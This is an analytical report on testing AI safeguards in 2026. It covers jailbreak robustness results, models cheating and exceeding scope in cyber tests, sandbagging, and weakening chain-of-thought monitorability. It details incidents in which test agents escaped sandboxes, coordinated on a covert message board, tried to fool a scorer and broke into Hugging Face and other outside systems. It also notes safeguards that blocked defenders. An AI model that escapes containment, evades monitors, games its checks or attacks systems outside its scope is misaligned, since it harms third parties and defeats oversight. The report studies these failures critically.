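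The embedded evaluators could make later promises easier to check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and wants them to verify that a company follows its safety practices and to report incidents. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture had people at Anthropic by the end of November, so the company has kept at least part of this promise. Evaluators with enough access could check when pre-training was due to begin, when it did begin, and whether staff used a new model for capability research during the 14-day wait. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full access that employees have, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and inconvenient.

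## What controlled tests show about safeguards

Evaluators inside a company can confirm that it ran its tests and installed its safeguards. Judging whether those safeguards work also requires knowing whether the model can do the dangerous thing and whether the safeguards stop it.

Testers switch off as many safeguards as possible when measuring what a model can do, because refusals would hide its capabilities. To test a safeguard itself, they leave it on and attack it. Some testers get special access for this work. OpenAI, for example, has given the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems and model variants with certain guardrails removed.

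The risk from a model depends on both what it can do and how well its safeguards work. A weak safeguard does little harm if the model can't do anything dangerous, and a dangerous model would be safe to release if its safeguard never failed. Alarming results from tests of a model without safeguards therefore don't measure the risk from the product that customers use.

### Can a model help a novice in the laboratory?

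Companies used to rely partly on written biology tests to rule out the possibility that their models could give serious help with biological weapons, since the models scored lower than experts. That stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But a written test can't show whether a novice could carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory.

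*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested their capabilities. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory, working through tasks that model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose the materials themselves. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

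The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The next table compares the result with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial, and with a forecast by specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events).

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

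Almost everyone failed, with or without AI. This is reassuring about novices in general, but it makes the comparison between the groups weak, because it rests on four successes in one group and five in the other. If three more people with AI had succeeded, their rate would have been 9.1%, about 1.4 times that of the internet group. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

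The researchers found more signs that AI helped when they looked at individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI increased success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

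That range includes both no benefit and the twofold gain that the invented company Alder chose as its threshold. So Alder couldn't have determined from even the largest trial of its kind whether its model had crossed that threshold. Alder's own test required only a workable plan, which a model can influence much more easily. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared similar groups on computer-based tasks. Scale Labs, which took part in that study, reports that novices with AI consistently outperformed the internet group, and outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks. A model could therefore cross a threshold defined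 by written work while staying below one defined by laboratory results.

The trial doesn't settle how risky newer models are. Four frontier models came out while it was running, and many more have followed. Participants may also have got less from the models than practised users would. Four in ten never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The trial tested only novices, so it can't show how much a model would help a trained team with a new design.

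In other respects, the study made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. UK AISI's internal studies are more worrying, because novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they looked for it. UK AISI has published few details of its studies, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

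People who think biological risk has been exaggerated can fairly cite the trial. It surprised most experts, and several lowered their risk estimates afterwards, according to a member of the trial team writing for METR. The forecasters also see a model's help as only one factor in the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold gain in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans.

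Such trials are too slow for release decisions. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The team member proposes two trials a year to check the faster tests. A company might then run a somewhat higher risk for a few months before a trial revealed it. That could be tolerable if the company can still tighten its safeguards, but it can't do so with an open-weight model because people already have their own copies.

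### How well do safeguards against misuse hold?

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer requests its developer wants it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of such requests. UK AISI has found one for every system whose safeguards it has tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Universal jailbreaks undermine the earlier calculation about Alder's filter, in which requests were independent attempts and only about 11 of the 20 would-be attackers got help. If all 20 had the same universal jailbreak, nearly all of them would get help, and the yearly risk of an attack would rise from 1.1% to about 2%. Blocking people after five requests would hardly matter, because the first request would succeed. A low failure rate on ordinary requests therefore offers little protection if one skilled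 person can find a jailbreak and share it before the company fixes the weakness.

UK AISI also found a large improvement in safeguards against biological misuse. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to break the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the newer system's. Several companies had added layers of protection in the meantime, including separate models that monitor conversations. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

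This roughly 40-fold increase is the closest we have to a measure of safeguards for the pace test. UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, which would be a 1.7-fold increase over six months. But hours of expert effort and task length are different quantities, and comparing two systems can't establish a trend. UK AISI also doesn't name the systems' developers, so part of the improvement could be a difference between companies.

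The strength of safeguards varies widely between AI systems. Among systems released at about the same time, UK AISI could break some with basic methods that anyone can find, while others took specialists many hours. Protection was usually much better for biology than for other dangerous subjects, and open-weight models were especially hard to protect because users can disable the safeguards. UK AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. The institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into their defences, which means a company that lags behind could improve without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

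In spring 2026, experts at UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that this took them about six hours.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares companies by name. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, used public techniques to try 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

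| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The failures of Grok and Gemini are strong evidence, because a single working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail. The zeros are weaker evidence. Suppose that FAR.AI's random attacks were a fair sample of everything attackers might try, and that each has a chance $p$ of success. The highest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of 1,000 failures in a row is given by

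$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.3\%$$

At that rate, someone who tried 230 different attacks would have an even chance of finding one that worked. The sample isn't representative, since FAR.AI deliberately left out more complex and expensive attacks. FAR.AI warns that a model with no failures "has not been certified secure".

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on who is attacking. Random search found 18 universal jailbreaks in Gemini, while expert-guided attacks found 231 with half as many attempts. Someone who made only 50 random attempts would have had about a 40% chance of finding none. If a company reports that its testers found nothing, readers need to know how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

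FAR.AI's cost figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, and its tests don't measure whether the answers would have been useful. The gap between companies still matters for the public, because a person who is refused by one model can try another. How much Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards protect the public therefore depends partly on what xAI and Google do.

The *International AI Safety Report* reached a similar view before most of these tests, in its November 2025 update on technical safeguards and risk management, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025). The update's main finding on misuse, as summarised in the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), was that safeguards had improved but "remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks". The UK government also acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable, but spoke of "huge strides".

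Imperfect safeguards can still be worth having. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. It estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025, so governments might have only that long to build the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

### What models do when nobody asks for harm

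A filter meant to stop malicious users may do little when an agent misbehaves on its own during a legitimate task. Testers study this by giving agents ordinary instructions and checking whether the agents follow them.

In July 2026, UK AISI reported on how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic performed on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated in some runs, with rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher. Asking the models didn't reliably reveal cheating because they often didn't admit it. More capable models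 didn't clearly cheat more often. UK AISI thinks training methods explain much of the difference between models, so developers have some control over this behaviour.

On 28 September, UK AISI published a more serious result from tests that gave GPT-6 Astra cybersecurity tasks with a limited scope in a fully simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, against targets outside that scope. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its written reasoning and went beyond them anyway. It exceeded them much less often when the testers stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

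The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the tested model was a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The 29.2% rate therefore describes the model without those classifiers, and the rate for the public product could be much lower. The figure is still relevant to safety because it shows how much the classifiers would have to block.

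OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs and Astra in none, according to a blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

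These results can all be correct. UK AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill, so if Sol tried as often as Astra but failed more often, it would look better behaved than it was. Astra may also have learned to respect boundaries in most situations but still cross them in a few that OpenAI's tests didn't include. A score of 0% on one set of tasks has the same weakness as FAR.AI's zeros. For an agent with Astra's abilities, a rare kind of failure can matter more than a better average.

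### Why test results are becoming less reliable

All these tests assume that a model shows what it can do and behaves as it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly recognise tests. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test would stay below a safety framework's threshold and never trigger the stronger safeguards.

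Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In its 2025 report, UK AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, but it had not seen one do so spontaneously. Cheating, by contrast, can make a model look more capable than it is.

One way to detect either is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI calls a model monitorable to the extent that reading this reasoning reveals misbehaviour, and it reported in September that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to sandbag without being caught, it succeeded. When they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

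Models quickly became better at altering their reasoning on request. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities tested 13 models and found success rates from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's later tests on reasoning of a particular length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

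OpenAI points out that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company has also seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Being able to deceive a monitor is different from doing so unprompted. But companies install monitors for cases where they can't assume a model will behave well, and a monitor that works only on a cooperative model offers little protection in those cases.

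Lower monitorability also makes good results harder to interpret. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80, while a newer model misbehaves in 80 tasks and the monitor catches 40. Flags have halved, but misbehaviour has fallen by only a fifth. OpenAI's halved flag count may reflect a real halving of misbehaviour, but the count alone can't show that.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used UK AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor. On 2 December, they reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

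Research on safeguards is advancing too. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, although OpenAI ran the tests itself and also uses attacks from earlier rounds to check new models. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research, had reduced all ten of the failures they targeted. If AI can do much of the work on safeguards, safeguards might improve as fast as capabilities. But researchers can only reduce failures they can measure, so this work also needs tests that models can't recognize as tests.

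OpenAI is looking for ways to monitor models that don't depend on their written reasoning, such as tracking the activity inside the model. UK AISI has tried a version of this to detect sandbagging. Its detectors worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

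## What incidents reveal about safeguards and oversight

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers have all published accounts of the attack, so it shows in unusual detail how a frontier developer's safeguards can fail.

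### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, as testers usually do when measuring capability, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access.

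Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that the specified weakness can't be used in 30–40% of the target programs. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved, a research prototype it never meant to release, to be highly persistent.

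*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The sandboxes shared one internal service, a store of software packages, and on 8 July agents discovered they could leave each other messages there by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also found previously unknown weaknesses in the service that let them reach the internet.

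Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and hoped files on the site would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as looking for the solutions online.

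On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group. They gained administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

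Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model from Z.ai instead, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). UK AISI and FAR.AI try to break such safeguards, but neither of their tests measures how much the safeguards hinder defenders.

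Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI began to uncover the incident on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in the company's own infrastructure. By then, agents were also attacking that infrastructure. Staff started to shut down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings and realised that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI took its first containment measures that day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

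OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to realise that its agents were probably responsible, and ten to tell the public. Counting from 8 July, when the agents first got onto the internet in this series of tests, it took 12 and 13 days. Hugging Face, which had much less information about the attacker, ended the attack on its own systems after two days.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Its report gives this sequence.

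| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | Around this time, a team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, after taking administrator control of it in June | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
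| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt service | OpenAI didn't detect this until its investigation after 19 July |

In June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff knew from monitoring that agents in this evaluation were using an improvised message board and probing the network. In early July they also knew that agents had taken over an internal service, but the tests were running again two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood the significance of the messages between agents.

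The isolation failed because so much of it depended on one shared service. Suppose a company surrounds its agents with three barriers, each of which stops 90% of escape attempts. If the barriers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all depend on the same server, an agent that takes over that server gets past all of them, and the chance rises to one in ten. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents made one attempt each, even independent barriers would let about 20 out. A message board would also allow one successful agent to teach the rest.

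OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind its research model and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common as training went on, because agents sometimes earned rewards for tricks that worked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

OpenAI says its commercial products have protections that the test lacked. In its preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and the standard setup of its coding product cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by more than 99%. But a company that saves its strongest protections for release leaves itself exposed to models it uses only internally, such as the one that led this attack.

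### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the shared service from the environment where the agents had worked, restricted internet access across its research systems, and began requiring virtual machines for risky tests. It also put two separate layers of network isolation around such tests. These measures address the weakness in the Alder example because taking over one server should no longer be enough.

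OpenAI previously focused on monitoring the written reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, and has now extended this monitoring to training and evaluation. When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The new default of pausing may matter more than the additional alerts, because in June staff received an alert, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

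OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI checked the system against an attack it already understood, and agents that run on Astra, which is less monitorable, may be harder to read.

### How independent was the review?

Wijk and colleagues had more access than outsiders usually get. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

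OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The report's scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how well it responded. The public therefore has an outside account of how the agents behaved, but must rely on OpenAI's own account of why its staff let the tests go on in June and what they knew in May.

The material was also far too long for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch. The researchers saw no sign that the agents had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

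The investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigations in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this. Shortly before the review began, METR had called for deeper investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Some authorities are making their own inquiries, and a group of State Attorneys General (2026) has asked OpenAI to preserve its records.

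### Other cases in 2026

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

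That same month, agents in the UK government's own tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

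In a fourth case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than the employees' claim about executives.

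The table counts delays from the start of each event. For Hugging Face, it starts with the break-in on 11 July.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Who disclosed it | Harm | Days to discovery / disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim saw it | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, code and private data | At most 2 / 5 |
| Hugging Face, as OpenAI saw it | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI | As above | 9 / 10 |
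| Anthropic's three cases | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Access to several hundred rows of company data; malicious code on 15 systems; stolen credentials | At least 84 / at least 91 for the earliest |
| UK AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | UK AISI | None found | 3 / 10 |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before disclosure, according to employees | By 7 September | Reuters, then OpenAI | Hijacked website | Unknown |

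*UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the date of UK AISI's disclosure. OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website in 2026, as Eastland reported.

Anthropic's delay, at 12 weeks or more, is the longest that can be calculated. It found all three cases within two days of starting to look, so it could probably have found the earliest ones in the spring. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed anything. UK AISI was much quicker and contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. But its runs began four days after OpenAI announced that test agents had attacked a real company. UK AISI admits it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

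OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks and the agents' persistence. The other cases make this combination look less rare. In two of Anthropic's three cases, Claude turned to real systems after failing to reach its simulated target. Some of UK AISI's tasks misled the agent into believing it couldn't succeed within the rules. Faulty tasks are common in large test suites, so developers should expect persistent agents to encounter them often.

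Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had false information about where it was. That false information explains why the attacks began better than it explains why they continued. In all four runs against one organisation, the older model Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but kept attacking it. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The British results are another reason for caution, because Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions there.

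### Why incident counts say little

It is hard to judge safeguards from incident counts alone. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reports 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The increase could come from more use of AI, more harm per use, or more thorough reporting. Assuming reporting stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by 22% if use doubled, but risen by 29% if use grew by only 20%.

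Counts also give trivial and serious events the same weight. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate incident monitor that draws on news reports. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), describes a fault that stopped people from uploading files for about four hours and caused only inconvenience. Another, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers all three of Anthropic's break-ins, so a simple count of entries would give them no more weight together than the outage.

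The number of reported incidents can also rise because companies have become more careful. Anthropic's cases became public only because the company looked for them, and a company that never checks its old transcripts would not find similar cases to report.

### What four years without a catastrophe can show

People who think present measures are adequate can point out that in the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, no AI system has caused a disaster that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

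This is evidence of safety, but statistically it is weak, for the same reason as FAR.AI's zeros. Suppose that catastrophes happen at random at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of four years without one is $e^{-4\lambda}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a quiet period is given by

$$e^{-4\lambda} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

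At 95% confidence, four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the coming year would be 53%, which is an upper limit, not an estimate. Much lower rates fit the record better, but the record can hardly distinguish between them. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96% if the rate is 0.01 a year and 67% if it is 0.1. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a 59% probability. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

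The rate may also change over time. Models in 2022 couldn't break into a company's servers on their own, so the early years are weak evidence about the danger from current agents. If the rate had doubled every year, the four years together would contain 15 times the first year's risk, so the limit would be 0.2 for the first year and 3.2 for the fifth, which excludes almost nothing. Better safeguards could also have lowered the rate, and the limit for the fifth year would then be below 0.75.

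Smaller incidents happen often enough to count, but using them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe also requires estimating how likely each was to become one. The cases above include at least seven in 2026 in which agents attacked or hijacked outside systems. At seven incidents a year, the annual risk would be about 7% if one in 100 led to a catastrophe, and 0.07% if one in 10,000 did. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it could change quickly as agents gain new abilities.

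### Two ways to read the record

The incidents offer some support for the view that present arrangements work. None of the known cases caused mass harm. Companies and testers found faults, published long and sometimes embarrassing reports, and changed their procedures. In several cases, ordinary defences outside the AI companies limited the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. Hugging Face expelled the agents, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a package registry automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude published it.

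But these defences weren't reliable. The harmful package had already run on 15 systems before it disappeared, and UK AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The agents were trying to pass tests, but an attacker who wanted to do damage could have used the same access to Hugging Face differently. OpenAI expects attackers to adopt such groups of agents soon.

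On a critical reading, the organisations responsible for the agents were slow to act, and they either investigated themselves or agreed the terms on which others could investigate them. OpenAI acted decisively only after agents had broken into another company, despite weeks of warnings, and Anthropic looked for its own cases only after OpenAI's became public. No general duty to report near misses applied, which is why the American congressman Greg Casar called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" that same week, according to The National (2026).

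The record so far favours the first reading on prevention of mass harm, although for the statistical reasons above it is weak evidence about the future. The critics have the better case on oversight. OpenAI wrote a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, but by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had evidence that led back to OpenAI. In the German wiki case, nobody outside OpenAI had yet connected the company to the incident, and it said nothing publicly until a journalist reported it.

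## What the laws require and leave out

Whether a company has to report an incident like the hijacked German wiki depends on where it operates and how local law defines an incident. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, finds British safeguards lacking on ten points, including incident reporting. The list can also serve as a checklist for other countries.

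### Ten gaps

The table's European column combines the AI Act with the safety chapter of its Code of Practice, a 2025 document that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. The Californian column follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Chinese column covers only the 2023 Interim Measures, China's basic rules for generative AI services open to the public.

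| Gap | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limits | No figure in the Act; under the Code, each company sets its own limits | The law defines a catastrophe; the company sets the thresholds | Rules on content, but no limit on catastrophic risk |
| Official access to models | The Commission can demand access, including to source code | None | Authorities can inspect services and demand technical help |
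| Independent verification | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | The company describes its approach to using outside assessors | Security assessment and filing for influential public services |
| Internal deployment | Partial, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market | Summaries of risk go to a state office, normally every three months | Outside the scope of the measures |
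| Evidence before release | Under the Code, a report to the EU's AI Office | A public report, no later than release | The same security assessment |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Providers report illegal content |
| Power to stop | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None in SB 53 | Authorities can suspend a service |
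| Irreversible release | No separate test for open weights | No separate test for open weights | No separate test for open weights |
| Liability | A separate directive extends product liability to software from 9 December 2026 | No new right to compensation | The provider is responsible for content |
| Whistleblowers | The EU's general whistleblower directive applies | Protection for employees, but not for contractors or former staff | No specific protection |

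The committee judges that the United Kingdom falls short on all ten points, as does US federal law. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, although general laws on fraud or hacking still apply to the companies.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an oversight office in its financial regulator. Illinois's law goes further on verification because it includes safety audits.

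Counting gaps doesn't measure safety, because a country could fill all ten rows with weak rules. The list also favours legal powers, since the committee wants legislation. The rows depend on one another too. An authority that receives an alarming report but can't restrict the model can do little except publicise the report or ask the company to stop. The EU is well ahead of California in its powers to restrict models, but neither has a good answer for open-weight models, which can't be recalled.

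### How a company's framework becomes a legal duty

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use.

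The law makes a previously voluntary document enforceable, but mostly lets the company decide what it contains. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It sets no limit on how probable such an event may be. It also excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion without any one theft coming near the threshold.

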